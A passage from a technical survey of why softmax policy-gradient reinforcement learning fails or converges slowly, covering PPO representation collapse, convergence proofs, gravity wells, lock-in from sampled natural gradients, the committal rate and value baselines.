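They then tried to balance a planar quadrotor, a simulated drone that flips over unless its two propellers push almost equally hard. The optimal policy sits on a narrow spike of the surface. When they started training at exactly that policy, the return fell after one epoch and never recovered. More exploration is a standard remedy for a softmax policy in a corner, but it would make this failure worse. Both papers use deterministic or Gaussian policies, not softmax ones.

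### Collapse late in PPO training

An agent can also learn well for a long time and then lose nearly everything it has learned. Dohare and colleagues had described this in PPO by 2023 and related it to the Adam optimiser, which most deep networks use to scale their updates. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) examined what happened inside the networks during this loss. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five seeds per setting. Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots.

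They tracked the feature rank of the policy network, roughly the number of independent patterns in its last hidden layer. During training, the inputs to this layer's units grew steadily, and in most tasks the rank eventually fell. In the worst cases, nearly all the units went dead, outputting zero whatever the agent observed. The network's output then depended only on a constant, so it was the same in every state.

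PPO reuses each batch of data for several passes. More passes made the collapse happen sooner, but with long enough training it happened at every setting Moalla and colleagues tried. They kept the learning rate constant and used no normalisation layers, so these results may not hold for training runs that vary the rate or add such layers.

PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far, can fail to prevent such a drastic change because it applies to each sampled state and action separately. Once the network represents many states in nearly the same way, an update for one state also changes the policy in all the others, including those whose own samples no longer contribute a gradient because of the clip. As the representation gets worse, the clip restrains updates less, and those updates damage the representation further.

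The collapsed Atari agents are the clearest case of a softmax policy failing for a different reason. A policy at a corner has entropy close to zero, as in the entropy collapse familiar from language-model training, but these agents had high entropy and chose almost uniformly among their actions in every state. No action was rare, so the factor π(a) was not suppressing the gradient, and an entropy bonus would have had little to correct.

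Moalla and colleagues describe the damage as irrecoverable, because the network has lost the ability to learn. That makes it as lasting as lock-in, though the policy has not converged to any single action. They made collapse less severe by penalizing changes to the hidden layer's inputs, a method they call Proximal Feature Optimization. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) addresses policy collapse in agents that learn one task after another.

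### Corrupted rewards

Faulty rewards can also make runs fail, whether the fault is accidental or deliberate. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, yet Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when they multiplied its rewards by less than 0.01. Deliberate corruption can be far more selective. In a softmax bandit with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, even starting probabilities and a step size of 1, an attacker could subtract 0.2 from the reward each time the policy draws the better arm. If the policy follows the average update, the better arm's probability falls to 1 percent after about 540 draws, and the attacker has altered only about 28 rewards. Pushing it down to 0.1 percent takes only about a dozen more alterations, spread over some 4,500 more draws, because the policy now rarely tries the better arm. Once the attacker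 stops, the policy needs about 5,000 exact updates to get back to even odds. In this example the softmax mechanism is, by construction, the reason so few alterations are enough and recovery is so slow.

### Evidence from 2026

Variation between runs is still common, but its size differs a lot between methods. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should use percentiles to measure the spread between runs, instead of reporting only how uncertain the average is. They found that normalisation layers narrowed the spread in PPO and left it mostly unchanged in SAC. The PPO result fits the account of Moalla and colleagues, whose collapsing networks had no such layers, but it doesn't show that the layers prevented dead units. Of four algorithms for continuous control, TD-MPC varied least and also learned from the least data.

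Some forms of reinforcement learning now show little sensitivity to the seed. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studied agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded data. Averaged over the algorithms, the variance in success rate between seeds ranged from 0.0025 to 0.0043 depending on the task, or a standard deviation of about five to seven percentage points. These agents may be consistent partly because they don't collect their own data, so an unlucky start can't deprive them of the experience they need, as it can with a policy that stops trying an action. The study did not isolate this effect.

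Whether a run counts as a failure can still depend on how long it was trained. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, reports on twenty PPO agents trained for each of four settings on a simulated security task. The agents with an altered learning rate or discount factor varied more and were still improving after 2.5 million steps.

*Zero Collapse* (2026) examined tasks in which the reward jumps abruptly, and sorted the runs by how they ended. In one set of REINFORCE experiments with a baseline, all three seeds led to one outcome at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and to another at 10⁻⁵. The outcome depended on the seed only at 10⁻⁶. A researcher who tested only one of the outer values would have seen no seed sensitivity.

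Fixing the seed no longer guarantees the same result either. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) used 100 seeds to train PPO agents to choose investments, then repeated a single seed on the same device. The repeats' returns relative to a benchmark ranged from −83.1 to +306.7 percent, covering 70 percent of the range across all 100 seeds. The seed does not fix the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and a different order changes the rounding. The paper suggests that a difference in the last digits of a score can change which investment the agent picks, and so change the data for its next update, but it did not measure this. Forcing the GPU to use a fixed order makes a seed repeatable, but it slows the computation and does not remove the spread between seeds.

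## Convergence proved, and shown to be extremely slow, 2019 to 2021

For decades, nobody knew whether policy-gradient learning with a softmax policy would reach the best policy, even under ideal conditions. Between 2019 and 2021, theorists proved that it always does eventually if the gradients are exact, every action in every state has its own logit, and training can start in any state. Further proofs then showed that this can take longer than any training run could last. Unlucky samples don't cause these delays, since all the proofs assume exact gradients.

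### A guarantee of reaching the best policy

Before 2019, the usual guarantee was only that policy-gradient methods converge, under mild conditions, to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Agarwal and colleagues describe this result as folklore. It is of little use for softmax policies, because their gradient approaches zero near every deterministic policy, good or bad.

One standard way to rule out bad stationary points is to show that the objective is concave. A concave surface is shaped like a single dome, so a point with no slope must be the top. The average reward of a softmax policy is not concave even with three arms, as Mei and colleagues showed using rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A uniform policy earns 0.6667 on this bandit, and a policy with probabilities 0.18, 0.32 and 0.50 earns 0.5180. The policy halfway between their logits earns 0.5917, slightly less than 0.5923,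 the average of the two rewards. If the objective were concave, the midpoint would earn at least the average.

In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient converges to the best possible expected reward, even though the objective is not concave. The result holds from any finite starting logits, with a small enough constant step size. The proof is difficult partly because the best policy is deterministic, and a softmax policy can only approach it by sending logits to infinity. The theorem rules out getting stuck permanently in this setting, but it gives no rate, so it allows for a policy that spends a billion updates near the wrong action first.

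Learning can fail without the condition on starting states. Mei and colleagues give an example in which each state is a separate bandit that always leads back to itself. If training never starts in one of these states, the agent never visits it, so the logits for that state receive no gradient and the policy there never improves. This failure comes from missing experience and would occur under many other learning rules too.

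### The rate and the constant c

In 2020 Mei and colleagues supplied the missing rate. Their argument for bandits is short. Write δ for the shortfall, the best arm's reward minus the policy's average reward. The best arm's own component of the gradient is its probability multiplied by its advantage, and its advantage is exactly δ. A vector is at least as long as any one of its components, so

length of the gradient ≥ π(best)·δ.

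Łojasiewicz inequalities like this one prevent the gradient from vanishing before the objective reaches its maximum. This version is much weaker than the usual form because it replaces a fixed constant with π(best), which can shrink during training.

The rest of the argument turns a large gradient into progress. With rewards between 0 and 1, the surface bends gently enough that an update with step size 0.4 raises the average reward by at least one fifth of the gradient's squared length. Let c be the lowest probability that the best arm ever has during training. Then

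δ(t + 1) ≤ δ(t) − (c²/5)·δ(t)².

Therefore, 1/δ grows by at least c²/5 per update, so the shortfall after t updates is at most 5/(c²t). Theorists write this as O(1/(c²t)), leaving out the constant factor.

The bound would be useless if c were zero, but the 2019 theorem rules that out. The best arm's probability tends to 1, so it can be small only during a finite opening stretch, and a softmax probability is never exactly zero. This proves that c is positive but not how large it is. The bound is proportional to 1/c², so it is 500/t if the best arm's probability never falls below 10 percent, but 5,000,000/t if it once falls to 0.1 percent.

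In a bandit, a uniform start keeps c from becoming small. If the best arm is at least as likely as every other arm, it has the largest gradient, because both its probability and its advantage are at least as large as theirs. Its logit therefore increases relative to all the others, so it remains the most likely arm after every update. Its probability never falls below its starting value of 1/K, where K is the number of arms, and the bound becomes 5K²/t. Any other start in which the best arm is the most likely also keeps its probability from falling below its starting value, but choosing such a start requires knowing which arm is best.

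The 1/t part of the rate cannot be improved. Mei and colleagues proved that, for any step size up to 1, the shortfall eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap. At a rate of 1/t, halving the remaining shortfall takes about as many updates as training has already used. Progress is slow at the end because the gradient also fades near the optimal corner, but by then the agent already receives nearly the full reward.

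A similar bound holds for decision processes with many states. Here c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action in any state at any time. The bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶, where γ is the discount factor, and this factor is 10¹² at γ = 0.99. With many states, starting from a uniform policy no longer guarantees that c will be reasonably large.

### Two starts that differ by 0.04

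Mei and colleagues used the same three rewards, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, to show how strongly the outcome can depend on the start. They compared two starting policies that both choose the worst arm 94 percent of the time. The policies differ only in how they divide the remaining 6 percent between the two good arms. Their average rewards are almost equal, at 0.153 and 0.149, but their first gradients are very different:

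| Arm | Reward | Probability, first start | Gradient | Probability, second start | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.038 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.050 | 0.94 | −0.046 |

Both good arms start with large advantages, about 0.85 and 0.75, because the policy's expected reward is still low. These advantages are similar, so the arms' probabilities determine which logit grows faster. In the first start, the best arm's gradient is nearly six times the second arm's, and the policy comes close to the optimum within 100 updates at a step size of 0.4. In the second start, the second arm's gradient is more than four times the best arm's, so the policy moves toward the second arm's corner and takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

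When we iterate the update from the second start, both good arms take probability from the worst one for roughly the first 40 updates, and the best arm rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent. The second arm grows faster and soon has almost all the probability. The best arm's probability then falls, reaching a low of about 0.4 percent after some 2,000 updates. It takes more than 5,000 further updates for the best arm to become as likely as the second.

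The turning point depends on the ratio between the best and worst arms. Let x be the probability of the best arm and z that of the worst, both small, with the second arm taking the rest. The policy's average reward is then

r̄ = 0.9 + 0.1x − 0.8z.

The second arm's advantage is 0.9 − r̄, or 0.8z − 0.1x, and its gradient is almost the same number because its probability is close to 1. The best arm's advantage is about 0.1, so its gradient is about 0.1x. The best arm gains on the second arm only if

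0.1x > 0.8z − 0.1x, which means x > 4z.

The best arm must therefore be four times as likely as the worst arm before it can start to catch up. This requirement is the same even though the second arm is hundreds of times as likely as either. The term 0.1x appears on both sides because the best arm gains in two ways. Its own logit rises, and its reward raises the average, which reduces the second arm's advantage.

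For three arms with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, the threshold is (r₂ − r₃)/(2(r₁ − r₂)). If the second arm's reward were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold would rise from 4 to 44.5. With more arms, every arm worse than the dominant one makes escape harder, in proportion to its probability and to how much worse it is. Every better arm makes escape easier. Mei and Osband still used this example and threshold in 2026 to explain self-trapping.

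The same calculation explains why the policy cannot stay trapped forever. The best arm always has a positive advantage, so its logit always rises. Near this corner the worst arm has a negative advantage, so its logit keeps falling, and the ratio of the best arm's probability to the worst arm's must eventually pass 4. But each arm's update is scaled by its own probability, so the worst arm's logit falls more and more slowly as the arm becomes rare. This prolongs the policy's preference for the wrong arm.

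The general bound greatly overestimates the number of updates needed here. With c at about 0.004, it guarantees a shortfall below 0.05 only after about seven million updates, nearly a thousand times as many as the policy needs. A tiny c is therefore a sign that training may be slow, but a poor predictor of how slow it will be.

### Gravity wells

Later in 2020 Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, gave the effect a name. They call the suboptimal corners "gravity wells", because a corner can draw in a policy that is following the exact gradient and then slow it down. Their main result is a lower bound on the delay. For any step size up to 1, there is a starting policy from which the shortfall stays at 0.9Δ or more for at least

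C/(Δ·π(best))

updates, where C is a positive constant and π(best) is the best arm's starting probability. A best arm that starts ten times rarer, or has a tenth of the gap, pushes this minimum up tenfold.

The two-armed bandit with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 fits the formula well. It takes about 540 updates to escape when the better arm starts with a probability of 1 percent, and about 5,000 when it starts with 0.1 percent. Both times are about half of 1/(Δ·π(best)).

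Mei and colleagues also measured escape times on bandits in which all the suboptimal arms give the same reward. As the best arm's starting probability became small, the escape time grew in inverse proportion to it. No arm in these bandits is worse than the dominant one, so the updates never favour the dominant arm, and the best arm's probability rises from the first update. A low starting probability is therefore enough to cause a long delay. Self-trapping makes the delay longer by first lowering that probability further.

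A policy can also pass through several wells in turn. In an example with five arms, the path passed near three suboptimal corners before it reached the best one. The shortfall fell in steps, with a plateau near each corner.

To test whether such delays occur only from carefully chosen starting policies, Mei and colleagues ran policy gradient on 20 six-armed bandits with random rewards between 0 and 1 and random starting policies. Each run lasted 30,000 exact gradient updates at a step size of 0.4, and they called a start good if the best arm's probability had reached 0.99 by the end. In runs from good starts, the shortfall quickly approached zero, while in runs from bad starts the policy kept choosing a suboptimal arm almost every time. When they let the runs continue, those from bad starts also converged, but took orders of magnitude longer.

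The bad runs failed because they escaped slowly, which is consistent with the convergence theorem. They don't contradict the guarantee for uniform starts either, because they started from random policies rather than the uniform one. The text doesn't give the number of runs in each group, so the experiment doesn't show how common bad starts are, only that they occur in a small sample of ordinary bandits even without sampling noise.

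Mei and colleagues tried two obvious remedies: taking much larger steps, and normalising the gradient so that its length no longer shrank near corners. Both did poorly even on simple bandits. A normalised gradient points in the same direction as the original, so it still favours the dominant arm wherever that arm's component is the largest. They concluded that the softmax itself was the root cause and proposed replacing it with a formula called the escort transform.

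### A uniform start that is still slow

The argument about uniform starts requires the best arm to have the largest advantage throughout training. This is always true in a bandit because each arm's average reward is fixed. With many states, an action's value also depends on what the policy does afterwards, so an action that leads to a good outcome can have a low value until the agent learns how to act in the states that follow.

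Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a decision process around this problem. No state has more than three actions, every action starts with the same probability, and training starts in every state equally often. They proved that exact gradients still need at least

(c₁/η)·|S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where the best possible values are close to 1. Here |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. The exponent on |S| itself grows exponentially with this horizon, so the growth is faster than exponential.

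The process is a chain in which the agent does best by repeatedly turning down a sure reward. In each main state it can do one of three things:

- stop, and collect about 0.5;
- continue down the chain, and collect nothing for now;
- gamble, which also pays about 0.5 and usually ends the episode, but has a small chance of carrying the agent two places down the chain.

Linking states lie between the main states, and in them the agent can again stop for a reward of about 0.5 or continue. At the bottom, one action gives a reward of almost 1 and the other almost −1. An agent that always continues and then picks the right action at the bottom gets nearly 1, so continuing is the best action everywhere above the bottom.

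At first the agent picks between the two bottom actions at random and earns about zero there. Continuing is therefore worth less than 0.5, so the exact gradient lowers the logit for continuing. This is the right update for the current policy, because an agent that can't yet choose well at the bottom earns more by stopping. But repeated updates make continuing increasingly rare, even though the agent will eventually need it.

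The delay then grows from state to state. While a state waits t updates for the state two places below it to learn, the exponential of its logit for continuing shrinks roughly like 1/√t. By then, the probability of continuing is about 1/t, and recovering would take on the order of t updates. This effect alone would make each state's learning time roughly proportional to the earlier state's.

The gamble makes the wait longer. Li and colleagues set the rewards so that gambling becomes slightly better than stopping once the state two places down has improved enough. Gambling then becomes the most probable action, and the logit for stopping falls nearly to the logit for continuing. The three logits in a state start at zero, and exact updates keep their sum at zero, so when two are low the third must be high. The exponentials of the logits for continuing and stopping are now both about 1/√t, so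 the exponential for gambling is about t. The probability of continuing is therefore about (1/√t)/t, or t^(−1.5), and the policy needs on the order of t^1.5 updates to recover.

Ignoring constants, each state's learning time is thus at least the 1.5th power of the learning time two places earlier. If an early state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes at least about 32,000, the one two places after that 5.6 million, and the next at the same spacing 13 billion. Even the first learning times are long, because the bottom level consists of many copies of the same state. Training is spread across these copies, so the first states need a number of updates proportional to |S|/η.

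Only a small fraction of the states lie on the chain. Li and colleagues attached large groups of states that feed into it, so that the average value over all states would stay poor, not just the values of a few. Most of the attached states can't reach a good value until the policy has learned to act well on the chain.

The process is artificial and very large. The theorem requires γ above 0.96 and a number of states at least proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is about 240 million at γ = 0.96. The proof also contains very small constants, including a factor of 10⁻¹⁰, that postpone the explosive growth. The result therefore doesn't predict how long an ordinary task will take, but it rules out any general guarantee that softmax policy gradient, with exact gradients and a uniform initial policy, will finish in time polynomial in the number of states and the horizon. The constant c in the earlier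 rate can be extremely small even when every action starts out equally likely.

Li and colleagues considered only constant step sizes and suggested that adaptive ones might help. The natural policy gradient avoids the problem in this setting. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it comes within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states there are. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is 200,000 updates. Li and colleagues see this difference as a possible reason why TRPO and PPO work well in practice. But the comparison assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out the sampling noise that can make natural-gradient methods get stuck.

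### Shared parameters can bring lock-in back

The convergence theorem assumes a separate logit for each action in each state. Large problems have too many actions and states for that, so practitioners compute the logits from shared parameters. In the simplest version, each arm a has a short list of numbers x(a), called features, and its logit is the dot product x(a)·θ. The adjustable parameters are now the entries of θ, which is shorter than the list of arms. An update that favours one arm therefore also changes the logits of others.

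Some sets of features create exponentially many local maxima, so no guarantee of global convergence can cover every set. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, looked for features that do allow global convergence. They compared four-armed bandits with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, using policies with only two parameters. Each arm's features form a two-dimensional vector, and the policy favours the arm whose vector has the largest dot product with the parameter vector θ.

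In the first bandit, the arrow for the 6 arm points east, 7 north, 8 west and 9 south. A policy that starts at the 6 arm can move through 7 and 8 to 9, with its reward rising all the way. The second bandit swaps the arrows for 7 and 8, so the 8 arm lies between 6 and 7, directly opposite the 9 arm. To reach 9 from the same starting point, the policy's reward would first have to fall, which never happens under gradient ascent with small steps. The policy converges to the 8 arm instead. Such lock-in under exact gradients is impossible when every arm has its own logit.

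Mei and colleagues showed that the order of the arms explains the difference. In the first bandit, a linear function of the features with weights (−1, −1) ranks all four arms correctly, giving them scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 from best to worst. In the second bandit, no weights can do this. Placing the 9 arm above the 8 arm requires a negative north–south weight, and placing the 7 arm above the 6 arm requires a negative east–west weight. Together these give the 8 arm a negative score and the 7 arm a positive one, so the 7 arm incorrectly ranks above the 8 arm.

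They prove that learning with exact gradients converges to the best arm from any start if a linear function of the features ranks the arms correctly and the features also meet a second condition, described below. The function's values needn't be close to the actual rewards. In the two bandits, the best linear fits to the rewards are about equally bad, with errors of 14.23 and 14.32, yet learning converges to the best arm in one bandit and gets stuck in the other. Earlier guarantees for related methods depended on the size of this error, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

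The second condition is that the dot product of an arm's features with themselves must exceed their dot product with any other arm's features. A step along an arm's own features then raises that arm's logit more than any other arm's. Without this condition, a perfect linear fit doesn't guarantee convergence to the best arm. Mei and colleagues proved this with three arms whose rewards of 4, 2 and −2 are an exact linear function of their features. The worst arm's features have a dot product of 1 with themselves but 4 with the middle arm's features. A policy that starts close to always choosing the middle arm never converges to the best arm.

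With separate logits, the ratio of the best arm's probability to the worst arm's always rises near the corner, which is why the policy eventually escapes. In the counterexample, the logarithm of this ratio changes near the corner at a rate proportional to π(best) − π(worst). The worst arm starts eight times as likely as the best, so this difference is negative and the ratio falls. Lowering the worst arm's probability therefore lowers the best arm's by a larger factor, so the difference stays negative and the ratio keeps falling.

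*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives a sharper feature condition for three arms:

(x(second) − x(worst))·(x(best) − x(worst)) > 0.

Near the second arm's corner, the sign of this product determines whether pushing down the worst arm raises or lowers the best arm relative to it. The product is 1 when every arm has its own logit and −9 in the counterexample above. The paper proves that a correct ranking is not enough without this condition, because there are bandits on which every constant step size then fails. Even when the condition is broken, some starts may still lead to the best arm.

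A correct ranking isn't necessary either. In a simulation by Mei and colleagues with six arms and two parameters, no linear function could rank the arms correctly, but the policy still reached the best arm. Even when the conditions hold, convergence can be very slow. On the first four-arm bandit, their run with the ordinary gradient used 8.5 million updates at a step size of 0.2, while the natural policy gradient run used 85.

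The natural gradient's success depends on a different property of the features, so it is not always safer than the ordinary gradient. It reaches the best arm from every start if and only if the best linear fit to the rewards gives that arm the highest score. The second bandit meets this condition, so the natural gradient succeeds there while the ordinary gradient gets stuck. Swapping the arrows for 8 and 9 in the first bandit reverses the outcome, with the ordinary gradient reaching 9 and the natural gradient settling on 8. These results all concern a single state, and Mei and colleagues leave the extension to general decision processes as an open problem.

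## Unlucky samples that commit a policy for good, 2020 to 2022

With exact gradients, the natural policy gradient leaves corners far faster than the ordinary gradient. But when the agent has to estimate the gradients from its own draws, the natural gradient can settle permanently on a worse arm, while the ordinary gradient still finds the best one in the end. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond variance reduction* that this can happen with only two arms.

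The trouble comes from a division. The natural gradient cancels the factor π(a) in the average update, and an agent that learns from draws can do this only by dividing each update by the probability of the action it drew. If it draws action A and receives reward R, the rule with a baseline b is

θ(A) ← θ(A) + η(R − b)/π(A),

and the other logits stay the same. Under the ordinary rule, the drawn action's logit rises by η(1 − π(A))(R − b), which fades as π(A) approaches 1. The natural update does not fade. An arm that already has nearly all the probability still gains about η(R − b) from every draw, so if R − b stays positive, the other arms' probabilities shrink exponentially.

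This example uses the same two arms, with constant rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The starting probabilities are even, the step size is 1 and there is no baseline. Under the natural rule, about 39 percent of runs never draw the better arm. Under the ordinary rule, about 4 percent of runs have not drawn it after 100 draws and 0.3 percent after 10,000, and this share keeps falling towards zero. Reducing the step size to 0.1 cuts the natural rule's share to about 0.1 percent, but no fixed step size brings it to zero.

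### Equal noise, opposite outcomes

Researchers had mostly valued baselines for reducing the variance of gradient estimates. Chung and colleagues tested whether variance is what matters, using two arms with constant rewards of 1 and 0. Let p be the probability of the better arm, and let θ be its logit minus the other arm's. With step size η and baseline b, drawing the better arm changes θ by η(1 − b)/p, and drawing the worse arm changes it by ηb/(1 − p). The average change is η for every baseline, but the variance is zero at b = 1 − p, where both draws change θ by η.

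They then offset the baseline from this optimum by h, so that b = 1 − p + h. The variance becomes η²h²/(p(1 − p)), which is the same for h and −h, but the outcomes differ. The table gives the change in θ, in units of the step size, when the better arm has a probability of 1 percent.

| Offset h | Change after drawing the better arm | Change after drawing the worse arm | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
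| −1.5 | +151 | −0.52 | Positive chance of lock-in on the worse arm |
| −0.5 | +51 | +0.49 | Converges to the better arm |
| +0.5 | −49 | +1.51 | Converges to the better arm |
| +1.5 | −149 | +2.52 | No lock-in on the worse arm, but no proof that the policy settles |

At this point the policy draws the worse arm 99 times in 100, so the sign of that arm's update determines which way the policy moves. With an offset of −1.5, each of these draws makes the better arm less likely, and the update never shrinks below half the step size. With the other three offsets, each draw of the worse arm makes the better arm more likely.

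The switch happens at h = −1. Near the bad corner, p is almost zero, so the baseline is about 1 + h. If h is below −1, the baseline is below the worse arm's reward of 0, and every draw of that arm makes the policy more likely to choose it again. The variance changes smoothly through this point, so the switch can't be detected from it. Chung and colleagues could not settle the case h = −1, though some of their simulated runs at that value seemed to get stuck.

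For a constant baseline of −1, they also proved a lower bound on the chance of drawing the worse arm forever. If θ starts at or below zero, it is at least

(1 − e^θ)·(1 − e^(θ − η))^(1/η).

With a step size of 0.5 and a 12 percent initial probability of choosing the better arm, the bound is 73 percent. When both arms start equally likely, the bound is zero, although the true chance is still positive. Chung and colleagues also ran 100 simulations of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 percent of the runs ended on the worse arm.

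The minimum-variance baseline is safe with two arms but not with three. On a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient with this baseline can converge to the second arm, while a different baseline with a larger variance reaches the best arm with probability one. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, and each draw of the second arm then makes that arm more likely. With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, every draw raises the best arm's probability, because the best arm's reward is above the baseline and the other rewards are below it. Choosing such a baseline, however, requires knowing roughly the rewards of the two best arms.

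They simulated this bandit with a policy that initially chose the best arm with probability 0.6 percent and the worst with probability 88 percent. In sets of 40 runs, many settled on the wrong arm when the baseline was 0.5 below the minimum-variance value, and some did at the minimum-variance value. None did when the baseline was 0.5 above that value or when it was the policy's own average reward, though learning was slower with the average reward. When the policy started out uniform, runs settled on the wrong arm only with the lowered baseline.

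The proofs don't extend easily to problems with many states, so Chung and colleagues ran experiments on a ten-by-ten grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one room, the two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room contains a goal worth 1. With the natural gradient and a baseline lowered by 1, agents got stuck in policies that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with raised baselines earned more reward but did not reach the optimum.

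With the ordinary gradient, raising or lowering the baseline made little difference on the same grid. When Chung and colleagues scaled the offsets to match the size of the advantages, raised baselines kept the policy's entropy higher but gave lower returns. A high baseline therefore protects against early commitment but does not always improve learning.

Chung and colleagues attribute the problem to collecting data with the same policy that is being updated. A bad update makes the next sample less informative, which leads to another bad update. If the agent instead samples from a separate policy that keeps every action reasonably likely, and reweights the updates to correct for this, the natural gradient converges in probability to the best arm with any bounded baseline. Their result requires the lowest sampling probability to shrink more slowly than 1/√t.

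### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned the idea of early commitment into a number that one can calculate for any update rule. Suppose that the agent draws the same action a at every step. The committal rate measures how fast the rule then drives π(a) towards 1. If the leftover probability 1 − π(a) shrinks like 1/t^α, the rate is α. In full, the committal rate of action a is

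κ(a) = the supremum of all α ≥ 0 for which t^α·(1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded as t grows.

The rate is zero if the leftover probability never approaches zero, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

If any suboptimal action has a committal rate above 1, the policy can lock into that action. As with the learning automata of the 1960s, a streak of one action can last forever if the probabilities of choosing a different action at each step have a finite sum, and the sum of 1/t^α is finite whenever α is greater than 1. A rule that reaches the best action with probability one must therefore have a committal rate of at most 1 for every suboptimal action.

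A low rate is not enough for success, though. A rule that never changes the policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing. The natural gradient with a baseline above the best reward also has a rate of zero, because it lowers the probability of whichever arm the agent draws, so the policy never settles on one arm.

With positive rewards and no baseline, the natural gradient's rate is infinite. Each draw of an arm raises its logit by at least η times its reward r, so after t draws in a row, the total probability of the other arms is at most a constant times e^(−ηrt). Mei and colleagues proved that under these conditions every arm, however bad, has a positive chance of ending up with all the probability.

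They found the same failure when they normalised the gradient to a fixed length, a method that also converges exponentially fast with exact gradients. With two arms and positive rewards, normalising a sampled gradient removes the reward's size from the update. Whichever arm the agent draws, its logit rises by η/√2 and the other's falls by the same amount. The average update therefore favours the more likely arm, even if it is the worse one.

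For the ordinary softmax gradient, the committal rate is exactly 1. Two arms are enough to see why. Suppose the agent keeps drawing the worse arm, which pays a constant positive reward r, and let u be the probability of the better arm. Without a baseline, each draw raises the worse arm's logit by ηru and lowers the better arm's by the same amount, so the difference between them grows by 2ηru. When u is small, this multiplies it by roughly

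exp(−2ηru) ≈ 1 − 2ηru.

That adds about 2ηr to 1/u at every draw, so after t draws

u ≈ 1/(2ηrt).

The chance that the unbroken run lasts for T draws is a product of factors of the form 1 − 1/(2ηrt), and for large T it shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2ηr)).

This tends to zero, so the agent is certain to draw the better arm eventually, but how soon depends heavily on the step size. With r = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the exponent is about −5.6, so a streak without the better arm is about 47 times less likely at twice the length. With η = 5, the exponent is only −0.11, and a streak has to be a billion times as long to become ten times less likely. From even starting probabilities, about 30 percent of runs at η = 5 have not drawn the better arm after 1,000 draws. An experiment that stopped after a million draws would still count about 14 percent of runs as failures, even though all of them would eventually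 draw the better arm.

A rate of 1 rules out an endless streak of one wrong action, but that alone doesn't prove convergence. Mei and colleagues proved that the ordinary sampled gradient converges in probability to the best arm when each arm's reward is constant. Later, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that the chance of settling on a suboptimal arm is zero, and *Small steps no more* (2025) proved convergence for arbitrary learning rates.

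### Speed against certainty

Mei and colleagues used the committal rate to prove a trade-off between speed and reliability. An algorithm that samples from its own policy can do at most one of two things:

- reach the best policy with probability one;
- converge to a deterministic policy faster than 1/t, with positive probability.

The theorem has two conditions. Drawing the best action every time must raise its probability at least as much as any other sequence of draws would. The algorithm must also have the same committal rate for the best action as for at least one suboptimal action. The ordinary, natural and normalised gradients meet both conditions when rewards are positive and there is no baseline.

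The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm reached the best arm with probability one and also had some chance of doing so faster than 1/t. The shortfall is at least the gap Δ times the probability left on the other arms, so that probability would also have to shrink faster than 1/t. The best arm's committal rate would then be above 1. By the second condition, some suboptimal arm would have the same rate, and the agent could commit to it for good, which contradicts reaching the best arm with probability one.

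The second condition captures the idea that the algorithm can tell good actions from bad ones only by drawing them. A baseline between the two best rewards violates this condition. With such a baseline, drawing the best arm makes it more likely at an exponential rate, while drawing any other arm makes that arm less likely. The natural gradient then converges both quickly and with certainty, but only because the baseline was chosen with prior knowledge of where the best reward lies. Mei and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could avoid the trade-off using only its own samples.

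They name one significant limitation of their results, which assume that each action always gives the same reward. The only randomness is in which action the agent draws. Lock-in is more striking in this setting because it can occur even though trying each action once would reveal every reward. But the trade-off remains unproved for noisy rewards, which bring additional difficulties.

The theorem still applies when the learner draws several actions before each update, as long as the batch size stays constant. A batch of B actions contains only the wrong one with probability (1 − u)^B, where u is now the total probability of the other actions. If u shrinks fast enough for an endless streak of wrong single draws to have positive probability, an endless streak of entirely wrong batches does too. Larger batches make lock-in less likely but do not rule it out.

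### Why a value baseline prevents lock-in

The usual baseline in practice, called a value baseline, is the policy's own average reward r̄ or an estimate of it. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), by several of the same researchers, proves that this baseline lowers the natural gradient's committal rate from infinity to 1.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a dominant arm's advantage is at most the leftover probability u, so each draw raises its logit by at most about ηu. This restores the damping that the division had removed. During an unbroken run, the logit grows only like log t and u shrinks no faster than 1/t, just slowly enough that the agent is certain to draw another arm eventually. Once it draws a better one, the policy's average reward rises above the dominant arm's, and further draws of the dominant arm start to lower its probability. Before that, the dominant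 arm gains from its own draws only while even worse arms pull the average down, as in self-trapping.

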